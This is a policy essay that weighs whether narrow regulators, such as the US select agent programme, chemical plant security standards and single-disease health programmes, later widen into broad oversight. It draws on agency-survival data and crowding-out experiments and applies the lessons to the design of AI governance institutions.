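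A 1989 criminal law reaches further, covering any biological agent, listed or not, that someone holds without a peaceful purpose, but prosecutors have to prove the person's intent. The United States therefore had a general ban on biological weapons but no general institution to inspect the laboratories where people could make them.

A list of named germs fails in several ways, most obviously by leaving out new ones. Scientists have to identify, name and study a germ before officials can consider listing it. Even then, officials sometimes have good reason to wait. In early 2004 they held off on listing the virus that causes SARS because doing so would have slowed research on an epidemic.

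It can also be unclear what a listed name covers. Congress made it a crime to possess material sharing 85 per cent of the smallpox virus's genome. Several related viruses are about 96 per cent similar to smallpox in their proteins, so read literally, the law might have covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Rules can also cover too little. Omsk haemorrhagic fever virus is on the list, but its genome can be made as two pieces of DNA, which the rules did not cover even though anyone with common laboratory tools could join them.

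The deeper problem is that people can alter germs or build them. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox made it kill even vaccinated mice. In July 2002, a month after the new law took effect, a team in New York announced that it had built working poliovirus from DNA ordered by post. The council's committee called the rules "necessarily backward-looking". They cover modified versions of listed organisms and some of their genes, but not a harmless organism that someone has made dangerous in a new way.

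The committee had been asked what scientific advances would be needed before a rule could classify organisms by what their genomes do rather than by name. It concluded that such a rule was not yet possible because nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would spread or kill. It thought that ability might be decades away, perhaps more than a century. That estimate now looks too long. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked. But designing such a virus is much easier than predicting how an unfamiliar virus will behave in people.

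In place of prediction, the National Research Council offered two ideas for consideration:

- *A sharper boundary around each listed name.* For each organism, experts would define which parts of the genome have to be present and how similar each part has to be to the original. A computer could then decide whether a given sequence counted.
- *A "yellow flag" for worrying sequences that are not on the list.* Scientists would collect them in a shared database, add evidence about what they do, and review which deserve a warning. Because the flag would carry no legal force, they could update it faster than the rules.

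The committee did not recommend adopting either system because it had not worked out the costs. It did firmly advise defining each name on the list clearly enough for a company selling DNA to apply it. The first system would make the list more precise and the second would add something general alongside it, but neither would give inspectors authority over an unlisted danger.

The list had grown to 79 agents by 2008, according to *Trimming tiers*, but has since shrunk. A 2010 executive order required officials to shorten it and rank the remaining agents. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced the removal of five more from January 2025, and the program gives the total as 63.

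The reason is that listing an organism makes research on it more expensive. One estimate in the council's report is that papers on select agents came to cost two to five times as much research money as before. Vaccine research also suffers, and APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's half of the programme, justified the latest cuts to the list as a way to help it. An institution that works from a list can therefore face steady pressure to shorten it, even while the danger from things not on it grows.

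The programme has still had some success at its own job. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, count about ten laboratories that had lost their right to use select agents by 2016, when only about 300 were registered, and about ten hazardous experiments that the programme had prevented by late 2021. They also describe several proposals to make inspectors assess each project's risk, partly to deal with engineered germs. The government adopted none of them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why, but suggest that inspectors may lack the expertise, or that the CDC may fear blame if it approves something that goes wrong.

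The U.S. government has added other measures alongside the list. In July 2026 the Trump administration announced an end to federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters germs in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a new board will review borderline proposals. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Even some scientists who want stricter rules fear that its vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

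This policy is based on what an experiment might produce, so it includes altered organisms that are not on the list. But it covers only federally funded research. A working group will look at private research later. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* had pointed to the same gap in 2024. The select agent rules apply to everyone, but only for listed pathogens, so a private company that engineers an unlisted virus may fall under neither those rules nor this policy.

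Each programme deals with the dangers its own tools can handle. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the "streetlight effect", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

Some reformers now want a single body. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes an independent agency that would take over the select agent programme and oversee all life sciences research, whoever pays for it. Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) makes a similar case and argues that the current rules have gaps in some areas and are too burdensome in others.

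Congress was willing to act in 2002 and passed that year's law with almost no opposition, so it might have been able to create a general laboratory regulator. But there was no strong campaign for such a regulator at the time, so the narrow law did not defeat one.

Canada is the best evidence that a general system was possible. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that it requires a licence for all potentially dangerous research on pathogens, including newly engineered ones. Applicants must assess the risks of their work and plan how to control them. Canada also lists certain pathogens and applies stricter rules to them. An AI law could copy this arrangement by requiring a licence and a risk assessment for any model above some level of ability, with the strictest tests for hacking and biological weapons.

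### Chemical plants: an exemption, then no programme

In October 2006 Congress attached a short section on chemical plants to a spending bill. It let the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for high-risk plants but exempted drinking-water and sewage works. Many of these held large amounts of chlorine gas, a disinfectant that can also kill people. At the sewage works serving Washington, DC, operators had been worried enough to replace the chlorine within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

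The section also barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, so the department could demand strong protection but could not order a plant to switch to a safer chemical.

The resulting programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, describes how it worked. Plants reported their chemicals, and officials picked out the riskiest plants, about 3,200 of some 45,000. Each had to write a plan that met 18 standards for things like fences, computer security and background checks. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections.

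Officials under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama told Congress that the water exemption was a gap. In November 2009 the House of Representatives voted 230 to 193 for a bill that would have closed it by having the Environmental Protection Agency regulate waterworks. The bill would also have let regulators require safer chemicals at the riskiest sites, but the Senate never voted on it. Water utilities did not want security officials deciding how they treated water, and chemical companies did not want anyone dictating their processes.

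After control of the House changed in 2011, Dan Lungren, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, supported a bill to extend the existing programme for seven years. According to Security Magazine's *House Subcommittee Approves CFATS Extension*, Lungren conceded there might be problems but said Congress should not "let the perfect be the enemy of the good". This was a mild form of crowding out, because the existing programme gave legislators a respectable alternative to the wider bill.

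In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owner had never reported the ammonium nitrate stored there to the programme. Congress renewed the programme the next year with better procedures but still kept the water exemption. The explosion had exposed poor enforcement at a plant already within the rules, so it gave legislators little reason to add a different kind of plant.

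The authority was temporary, so Congress had to keep renewing it, and the American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act* counts four renewals. Congress could have widened the programme each time, but opponents could also use the renewals to block expansion. In July 2020, the president signed a three-year renewal the night before the programme would have expired. ILTA, a trade association for companies that store liquids in bulk, then told its members that it had "successfully fought efforts to expand" the standards beyond terrorism.

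In July 2023 the House passed another extension by 409 votes to 1. The Senate could act in time only if no member objected, and Senator Rand Paul did, arguing that Congress should first check whether the programme duplicated other rules. The authority expired on 28 July. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme.

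Members of both parties have tried to restore the standards. *Garbarino Amendment* (Garbarino, 2024) proposed setting aside $70 million to run them, and 3E, a chemical safety company, describes another attempt through the annual defence bill. Industry groups that had resisted a wider programme wanted the old one back. None of this had worked by September 2026, when GAO found the programme still shut.

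The companies mainly miss having workers' names checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, which only the government can do. The programme was checking about 500,000 people when it ended, and over its life the checks identified 13 people on the list. They cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting anyone the checks deterred. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department refused, partly because it no longer had the legal framework that had supported the checks.

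The agency has also lost much of its capacity to run the programme. GAO's auditors could not use the old inspection data because the agency no longer keeps it in a form they could readily review. Chemical security staff fell from 214 in the 2024 financial year to 52 in 2025, because of wider cuts at the agency rather than directly because of the lapse. A restored programme would therefore have to start largely from scratch. Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One recalled that their old contact had brought in police, firefighters and a railway company when an illegal campfire spread to the plant's fence.

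Of the three cases, chemical plants offer the best evidence that broader oversight was possible. In 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill that would have pushed plants towards safer chemicals, but industry lobbying stopped it. In 2009 a wider bill passed one chamber of Congress. Neither event shows that the Senate would have passed a general law. The narrow programme cannot have caused the 2002 bill's defeat, which came four years before the programme existed, but it may have contributed to the failure of the 2009 bill.

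### What a different law could have prevented

Each measure stopped growing for a different main reason. The select agent rules stayed tied to a list because of their legal text, underground tests stayed out of the test ban in large part because public pressure faded, and the chemical programme ended because its legal authority expired. Better drafting could help with the fixed list and the expiry, but would do much less about the loss of public pressure.

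The select agent rules let officials add hazards to the list, but every entry has to be an organism or a toxin, and the danger may lie in what someone has done to an organism. An AI law that listed forms of misuse and let officials add more could fail in the same way. Officials might add fraud, sabotage and election interference but never cover a model that acts without anyone asking it to. Their power to add hazards would need to cover anything a model might do that could cause mass harm, whether or not a person intended it.

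An expiry date gives advocates a regular chance to ask for more, because legislators have to return to the subject, but it also puts the existing powers at risk. The chemical programme had several such chances, yet the water exemption survived them all, and a single senator was enough to end the programme. Advocates could instead ask for a deadline by which Congress has to vote on widening the law, with the existing powers continuing if it does nothing.

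Lost public pressure is harder to fix. The preamble of the 1963 treaty committed its signatories to keep negotiating, but they went 14 years without serious talks on a full ban. A promise to address loss of control later could be just as weak. It would help if the first law made the next step automatic, for example by requiring tests for loss of control as soon as models pass a set score on hacking tests. Opponents would fight that clause hardest while the bill was in Congress, but advocates would also have the most public attention then.

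If a general measure was never attainable, the break-even formula justifies a narrow one that has any chance of widening. That condition was nearly met for the test ban of 1963, and probably for the select agent law, since there was no campaign for a broader law. It was not nearly met for the chemical programme, at least in 2009. These cases are therefore strong evidence that narrow mandates can stay fixed for decades, but weaker evidence that winning them was a mistake.

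## Counts across many organisations, policies and health programmes

The CDC took on a broader role, while the chemical plant programme closed. The largest counts of how often each outcome happens cover international organisations and American federal agencies, because AI regulators are still too few and too new to provide such counts. Very roughly, a new agency has a two in three chance of lasting ten years, and a narrow one rarely takes on a whole new field in that time.

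### How often international organisations take on new fields

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. For each year they recorded which of 25 policy fields, such as health, trade or energy, an organisation was responsible for. They also searched its founding documents for language that left its purpose open, such as the European Union's "ever closer union". They call organisations with open purposes general-purpose and the others, such as the International Whaling Commission, task-specific.

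| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 32 | 44 |
| Policy fields added between founding and 2010, on average | 6.2 | About 1 |
| Policy fields added per year, on average | 0.185 | 0.022 |
| Members, median | 10 | 110 |
| New members per year, on average | 0.31 | 1.3 |

At these rates, a general-purpose organisation took on a new field about every five years, and a task-specific one about every 45.

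Hooghe and colleagues explain the gap by what the members have in common. States that share a region, a religion or a legal tradition trust each other enough to sign an agreement without settling everything it will cover. They can then bring each new problem to the organisation, and Haas argued that solving one problem often creates another. States with less in common want to know exactly what they are agreeing to, so they write a precise contract. The contract lets almost any affected country join but limits the organisation to its original problem, so it normally enters a new field only if that problem spreads there.

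The evidence that an AI body needs an open-ended founding text is weaker than the table suggests, because founders choose the wording, members and scope together. Hooghe and colleagues themselves think "it makes little sense to say that the contract causes the policy portfolio". In the *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"*, shared values and open wording both go with faster growth in most of the statistical models, but in one model that includes both, only the effect of shared values stays clear. Advocates can't give a treaty's members a common history by changing its wording.

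This is discouraging for anyone who wants a general AI body that includes both the United States and China. On this theory, rivals would agree only to a narrow body, and it would stay narrow. A dozen like-minded countries could reach an open-ended agreement more easily, but it would leave out at least one of the two countries that matter most. The United Nations is an exception, because it has an open-ended purpose even though the statistical model puts the chance of that at only 13 per cent for an organisation with such varied members.

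The count also misses broadening within a field, which is the kind that matters most for AI. It uses only 25 fields, so it would not register the CDC's move from malaria to cancer, since both are health, or the ozone treaty's move to gases that warm the climate, since both are environment. A step from misuse to misalignment would probably fall within one field too. The rate of 0.022 a year may therefore be too low for that step, because it leaves out such moves, or too high, because it includes a move into any new field while advocates need one particular addition.

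Even so, it is a useful check on the earlier worked example, which assumed that a surviving narrow body has a 3 per cent chance of widening each year. At 2.2 per cent a year, the chance of widening within eight years would be about 16 per cent instead of 22, which is still above the break-even of 6.6 per cent.

### What the staff do, whatever the mandate says

An international organisation's work can change while its formal mandate stays the same. For *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) collected 630,500 job advertisements that 234 organisations posted between 2007 and 2024. Liu labelled about 3,100 advertisements by hand and used them to train a language model, which sorted the full collection by policy field. The formal remits of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO have hardly changed in decades, but the policy fields in their advertisements have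 changed a good deal. About 40 per cent of the work that the International Atomic Energy Agency advertises lies outside energy, including the use of nuclear techniques to develop new seeds for farmers.

Liu then looked at what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using a sample of organisations whose mandates did not centre on AI or telecommunications. For each one, Liu checked whether the member with the largest economy talked more about AI in its United Nations speeches. Where it did, the organisation's advertised work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points relative to bodies whose mandates were remote from the subject, such as an African bureau for animal resources. Where that member showed no new interest, organisations did not expand in this way.

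Most of the measured rise was probably in telecommunications, because AI alone made up well under one per cent of advertised work across all the organisations. The pattern is more convincing than the size of the effect, partly because the reverse also happened when US-dominated organisations cut back their climate work after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

Capacity transfer therefore seems much more common than formal broadening, and easier to undo. In Liu's interviews, former senior officials of the International Monetary Fund said that in quiet times its leaders looked for new subjects to stay relevant. American officials complained of "mission creep" under both Biden and Trump. An AI security office could likewise start hiring people to study loss of control while the government cared about it, and stop when the next government didn't. Lasting broadening would still need a written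 change to the office's mandate.

### How long agencies last

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies on his list for 1923 still existed in 1973. By contrast, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of the 426 agencies the government created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of 1997. The article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

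Much of the disagreement comes from which agencies each study counted. An agency that opened in 1900 and closed in 1910 never appeared in Kaufman's sample, so the agencies he followed had already survived their early years. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency starts. They attribute this to politicians needing time to learn whether an agency is worth keeping.

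Kaufman's second list, for 1973, similarly left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, including many that the government set up for the Depression and the Second World War. He also counted only agencies inside cabinet departments, which may be better protected than independent ones, while Lewis included both kinds.

Lewis also used a broad definition of closure, counting an agency as closed if Congress or the president abolished it outright or if its name, place in government and functions all changed. Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and created a new board to continue its remaining work. At about the same time, it closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its functions. The 59 per cent includes both kinds of outcome, which are very different for the narrow-first strategy.

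A third count falls between the other two. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent American agencies from 1933 to 2011. Dividing closures by the years of observation, summed across agencies, gives rates that are easier to compare.

| Agencies followed | Number | Closed | Closures per 100 agencies a year | Would last ten years at that rate |
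|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already open in 1923, followed to 1973 | 175 | 27 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Created 1946–97 | 426 | 251 | 3.8 | 68% |
| Independent agencies, 1933–2011 | 142 | 74 | 1.5 | 86% |

The risk changes from year to year, although the last column assumes it is constant. Among the independent agencies, 41 of the 74 closures came within 12 years of founding. Roughly 70 per cent of all the independent agencies lasted longer than that, close to the 68 per cent for the agencies that Lewis followed. An AI office that opened now would be a new agency, so these figures are a better guide to its chances of lasting than Kaufman's.

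If the survival rate in the earlier example is 68 per cent instead of 80 per cent, the break-even chance of widening rises only from 6.6 to 7.7 per cent. Survival would have to be far lower than this to determine which of the two strategies is better.

An agency's risk of being closed depends partly on how it starts. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. The yearly risk was about two thirds higher under a president from a different party than the one who oversaw the agency's creation. It more than tripled if one party had created the agency while controlling both the White House and Congress, and the other party later controlled both. Among the independent agencies in the data, those with the smallest budgets were about three times as likely to close as the rest. A small AI testing office created by presidential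 order starts with two of these disadvantages.

Good performance may do little to protect an agency from closure. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close those that earlier ministers had created. Heavy media attention strengthened this tendency, while meeting performance targets gave no detectable protection. Replacement agencies performed no better. Carpenter's bureau chiefs expanded their bureaus by building a reputation, but being well known could also put a British agency at greater risk of closure.

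### Changing the mission before Congress asks

Boin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agencies that adapt live longer. They read each agency's entry in the official government manual, year by year, and recorded every purpose the agency added to or removed from its mission statement. Forty-two of the 142 agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed theirs at least 20 times.

By their averages, an agency added a purpose about once every nine years and dropped one about once every eleven. Most additions therefore replaced something, and the typical agency's list grew by about one purpose in half a century. An AI office might add loss of control to its mission and drop something else that advocates cared about.

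Overall, changing an agency's mission made no clear difference to its survival, but the timing of the change did. Agencies that changed their mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting them were about seven times as likely to close as other agencies, and those that did so two years before were about four times as likely. Agencies that changed their mission two years after the law had about an eighth of the usual risk of closing. Boin and colleagues suggest that an unprompted change draws political attention and makes people think something is wrong.

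Another explanation is that something *was* wrong. An agency that expects Congress to act against it may rewrite its mission to try to save itself, and then close anyway. The estimates also rest on few cases, since early changes of this sort account for only about 50 of the 4,885 yearly observations. And a mission statement is an agency's own description of its work, which may be out of date or flattering.

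Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that an ambitious director can widen an organisation's role just by announcing it. A director of an AI security office would probably do better to begin some work on misalignment that the existing mandate allows, show legislators the results, and ask them to write that work into law.

### Weak climate policies before carbon prices

Climate policy offers a test of a related idea, that weak rules make strong ones easier to pass. Many economists consider a carbon price (a tax or permit system that charges for emissions) the most efficient climate policy, but it is unpopular. Subsidies and efficiency standards might make a carbon price easier to pass by making clean energy cheaper and creating companies that want stricter rules.

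Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, studied 15 large economies and other major emitters that had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. They sorted climate policies into eight types, such as regulations, subsidies and research funding, and worked out the order in which each country tended to adopt them. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15 countries and next to last in two more. If the order were random, it would have come last in about two. In the journal version, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, they call such sequences "a consistent pattern in the data".

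On average, the earlier policies preceded the carbon price by about 5 years in the EU countries, 10 in Switzerland and 18 in Canada. This sequence gives some support to Dickens's hope that weak rules lead to strong ones, but strong AI rules that took as long as Canada's carbon price would arrive in the 2040s.

None of this shows that the weak policies caused the carbon prices. Public concern about the climate could have produced both. Linsenmeier and colleagues found that countries adopting a price in a given year had already used about 11 more of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector than countries without one. But the link weakened when they took account of wealth, education, corruption and fossil fuel reserves, so these differences between countries explain some of it. Plans for a carbon price could also have led to the weak policies, since a government that already intends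 to tax carbon has good reason to subsidise alternatives first, so that the tax hurts less.

The choice of countries is also a problem. The sample includes only countries that reached a carbon price, so it leaves out those that stopped short, such as the United States, which by 2020 had a wide range of climate policies but no national price. Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland, all pioneers of carbon pricing, are missing because the data on their other policies were incomplete. If some of them taxed carbon before doing much else, the pattern would be weaker. Five of the 15 countries got their price through a single EU decision, so there are really only 11 separate cases.

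The study is evidence against the strongest form of the crowding-out argument, in which a weak measure makes a strong one impossible. At least 15 countries passed many weak measures and then a strong one. The data can't rule out that some of them would have passed the strong measure sooner without the weak ones.

Countries that adopted carbon pricing later seem to have needed fewer policies beforehand, after allowing for differences such as wealth. Linsenmeier and colleagues think cheaper technology and copying from other countries may explain this. If AI policy works the same way, a country that regulates late could skip some of the steps. The comparison is limited because a carbon price is a stronger tool against the same emissions, whereas the narrow-first strategy needs a body to take on a danger it was not set up for.

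### One disease or the whole health system

People in global health have argued about narrow and general programmes for half a century. In 1978 governments met at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and called for primary health care for everyone, meaning local services that can treat whatever illnesses people have. A year later two American researchers, Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren, replied that poor countries could not afford this yet. They proposed an "interim strategy" of concentrating on a few diseases with cheap remedies. Their proposal closely resembles the narrow-first approach to AI institutions, including the promise that broader services would come later.

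Supporters of single-disease programmes point out that donors like a clear target and can see whether they are reaching it. Critics say these programmes hire away nurses, build their own supply chains and weaken ordinary clinics. There is evidence for both sides, depending on which resource one looks at.

Nigeria is the best-known example of capacity transfer. In July 2014 a man infected with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Nigeria had been running an emergency centre for polio since 2012, and the government put the centre's deputy manager in charge of the Ebola response. Doctors from the polio programme also joined the response. Health workers traced almost 900 people who might have been exposed and made about 18,500 visits to check on them. Twenty people fell ill and eight died, and in October WHO declared the country free of Ebola.

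Polio workers already knew how to map a neighbourhood, go from door to door and report daily to one command centre, so they could use the same routine against a disease that was new to them. Nobody had to amend a mandate. The same could hold for an AI incident team that moved from handling hacking to handling a misbehaving model.

Nigeria also had some luck. The outbreak began with one traveller, and hospital staff refused to let him leave. Liberia, where thousands died, had far fewer doctors, and cases were crossing its land borders before anyone recognised the disease. So we can't tell from comparing the two countries how much of the difference came from Nigeria's polio programme.

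Studies of PEPFAR, the large American HIV programme that began in 2003, cover many more places. Eran Bendavid and colleagues reported in 2012 that adults in nine African countries where the programme concentrated its money had about 16 per cent lower odds of dying from any cause than adults in 18 other African countries. HIV treatment alone could account for this large benefit, so the result doesn't show what happened to other care.

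The health economist Karen Grépin directly studied how HIV aid affected other care in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010. The aid seemed to increase some services for pregnant women, such as blood tests, but in some countries it reduced childhood vaccination, especially where health workers were scarcest. A later comparison by researchers at KFF, an American health policy organisation, and Brandeis University found that maternal and child deaths fell more, and vaccination improved more, in countries that received PEPFAR money than in those that did not. This conflicts with Grépin's finding on vaccination. The later comparison covers more countries and a longer period, but recipients of PEPFAR money often received other health aid too, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

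Grépin's result is mixed because equipment is easier to share than staff. A laboratory that tests blood for HIV can test it for other things at little extra cost, but a nurse who spends the morning on HIV patients cannot vaccinate children at the same time. The same would be true in an AI office. Few people can test the most capable models well, and if a programme on hacking risks hires most of them, fewer are left to test for misalignment.

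Sharing also creates dependence on whoever pays for the original programme. PEPFAR withdrew from some Ugandan clinics between 2015 and 2017. In a later survey, about half of the clinics that lost support reported that they had stopped their HIV outreach, compared with almost none of those that kept their support. The 2025 cuts were much larger. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid that January, and by spring about 70 per cent of the countries in a WHO survey reported disrupted health services. WHO also warned that a network of more than 700 laboratories that track measles and rubella might close, because the United States had been its only funder.

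These reports describe disruption in the first months, and many of the larger death figures come from models. The freeze shows how much other work can depend on one donor's interest in one problem. It does not show that single-disease funding is more fragile, because the freeze also hit general health programmes.

### Old institutions with new AI duties

The closest thing to a count for AI is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of laws and institutions in the European Union and in countries that have no frontier developer of their own. It records rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents, and it notes where a rule is missing.

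About four in five of the institutions in the survey have mandates that predate general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). Only nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators. Governments have mostly given AI to bodies they already had, as lawmakers short of time and money would. This gives advocates a reason to look at existing regulators before campaigning for a new one, much as the CDC could use its parent agency's powers.

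But an old regulator that takes on AI differs from a narrow AI body that widens its remit. A data protection authority, for instance, started with personal data and came to deal with AI when companies began using it. Advocates can't learn from its history whether an office for AI-aided hacking would go on to study loss of control. The survey also covers institutions only as they were in July 2026, so it doesn't track changes in their work and would miss failed attempts to extend a mandate.

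One drawback of reusing existing regulators is that they usually supervise the companies that use AI, not the ones that build it. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties tend to follow these existing supervisory relationships. Bans concern what a person or company does with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do, so officials often have to wait for harm before they can act. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

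Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Several governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none can act on what they find. Their powers are narrow even where they cover many hazards. An evaluator could find signs of misalignment and have no one to report them to who could stop a release.

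## Experiments on whether a small measure weakens support for a larger one

Survey experiments test whether a small measure weakens support for a larger one by choosing at random who hears about the small measure. Researchers use them because nobody can observe whether a country would have adopted a carbon price sooner without its weak climate policies. Most of these experiments concern climate policy, and their results conflict. In some, the small measure does reduce support for the larger one, but under conditions that only partly match a campaign for AI oversight.

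### A green default next to a carbon tax

In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments that are the closest to the AI case, because both the small and the large measure were government policies. The small measure was a nudge, a rule that steers people without forcing them. It would have power companies put customers on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The large measure was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions.

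In the first experiment, 201 people from a website for paid online tasks imagined they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, and 70 per cent accepted it. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent chose the tax.

Later experiments changed the description of the tax, the order of the questions and the policy area. For retirement, the small measure was automatic enrolment in an employer's pension plan and the large one was an expansion of Social Security, the US public pension.

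| Participants compared | Large measure | Small measure | Support for large measure, alone or first | Support with small measure alongside or first | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | Green default | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 401 online | Carbon tax | Green default | 72% | 63% | Borderline |
| 399 online | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Green default | 46% | 38% | No |
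| 402 online | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Green default | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 400 online | Carbon tax, costs stressed | Pension default | 44% | 44% | No difference |
| 409 online | Carbon tax | Green default | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 401 online | Social Security | Pension default | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 321 policy graduates | Carbon tax | Green default | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 320 policy graduates | Social Security | Pension default | 64% | 54% | Borderline |
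| 379 online | Carbon tax | Green default | 70% | 60% | Borderline |

The pension default had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to pass two measures at once. The small measure weakened support only when it seemed to address the same problem. This complicates the narrow-first strategy, because a body whose work is close to the broader problem may find it easier to broaden but may also crowd out something larger. Misuse testing, for example, is more likely than deepfake work to lead to work on misalignment, but an office that tests AI models for danger also looks much more like a substitute for a general AI regulator than a deepfake law does.

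The effect ran in only one direction. People who decided on the tax first were just as willing to back the nudge afterwards, at about 86 per cent. If AI policy works the same way, asking for the general body first would not reduce support for the narrow one.

The last experiment tested two remedies. Support for the tax was 60 per cent among people who considered the nudge first. It was 72 per cent among people who also read that the nudge would do little about total emissions, and 73 per cent among those who also read that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed. This suggests that campaigners who tell legislators plainly that a hacking office won't catch a model pursuing its own aims might protect the later campaign without losing the office. The experiment didn't test the effect of admitting that a small measure is the start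 of something bigger, which is harder to admit than that the measure is small.

### The feeling of having done enough

In Japan, political scientist Seth Werfel tested whether people's own efforts could have the same effect as a mild policy. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, a national campaign urged households to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people. Half filled in a checklist of the energy-saving steps they had taken, and the rest got either a description of the campaign or no information, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Those who filled in the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

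Werfel's explanation, in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), is that the checklist made people feel they had already made enough progress. Several follow-up surveys fit this. Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reports that when about 200 people from the other groups later filled in the checklist, those who ticked the most boxes turned against the tax the most. A checklist with one very easy action made no clear difference. But people who ticked a box to say recycling was important were 15 per cent less likely to support the tax, and the drop was largest among those who cared most about the environment.

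This mechanism should be weak among the public, because a voter whose government opens an AI testing office hasn't done anything personally. It may be stronger among legislators, who sit through the hearings and cast the votes. A senator who has backed three AI bills may feel much like a householder who ticked many items on the checklist. The result about committed environmentalists is also concerning, because advocates would need the legislators who care most about AI to support the second bill.

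### Why other experiments find nothing

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) propose that small measures compete with large ones for attention. In two experiments with 1,800 people in total, some participants read about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about taxes and similar reforms. The first group then proposed more policies aimed at individual behaviour, put more of the responsibility on individuals, and were more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one seeking wider reform. By analogy, a year of debate about deepfakes could lead people to propose more deepfake laws.

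But Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) found no crowding out in any of the three groups when they extended this work to 303 people in Iran, 308 Australian students and 624 members of the Australian public (*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*). Participants rated the effectiveness of eight or ten climate measures. Some rated mostly or only lifestyle changes, and others mostly or only government policies. Support for government policy afterwards was about the same whichever kind they had rated.

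How much this counts against the effect depends on the sample sizes. Crowding out averaged about 0.3 standard deviations across the 2019 climate experiments. By a rough calculation, comparing two groups of 100, as in Iran, would detect an effect of that size a little more than half the time. With two groups of 200, as in the Australian public, the chance is about 85 per cent. So the third result is fairly strong evidence that merely reading about small measures does less than the 2019 experiments would suggest. However, the 2019 participants could enact a small measure, at least in imagination, while nobody in these samples could. Being able to choose an easy option may matter more than reading about one.

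Ghasemi and colleagues cite eight earlier papers that found crowding out and five that didn't, or found it only in some conditions. In one of the eight, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), respondents from the agricultural sector thought about cheap ways to cut emissions before giving their views on national policy. Counting papers can't settle the question, because surprising effects are easier to publish than null results.

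The most useful of the five for AI is *Moderating spillover* (2021), by Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber. They found that thinking about one's own green behaviour lowered support for climate policy only when the policy's costs fell on individuals rather than industry and people didn't connect their behaviour to their values. When they did make that connection, support rose. A general AI regulator would put most of its direct costs on a few companies, so voters have less reason to prefer an easy alternative than they do with a carbon tax. The companies have strong reason to prefer one, and they can lobby for a small measure as a substitute.

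Campaigners can influence the second condition. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting a small action as a step towards a larger goal. For AI, that would mean calling a testing office the beginning of oversight, as honest campaigners for a narrow-first approach would do anyway.

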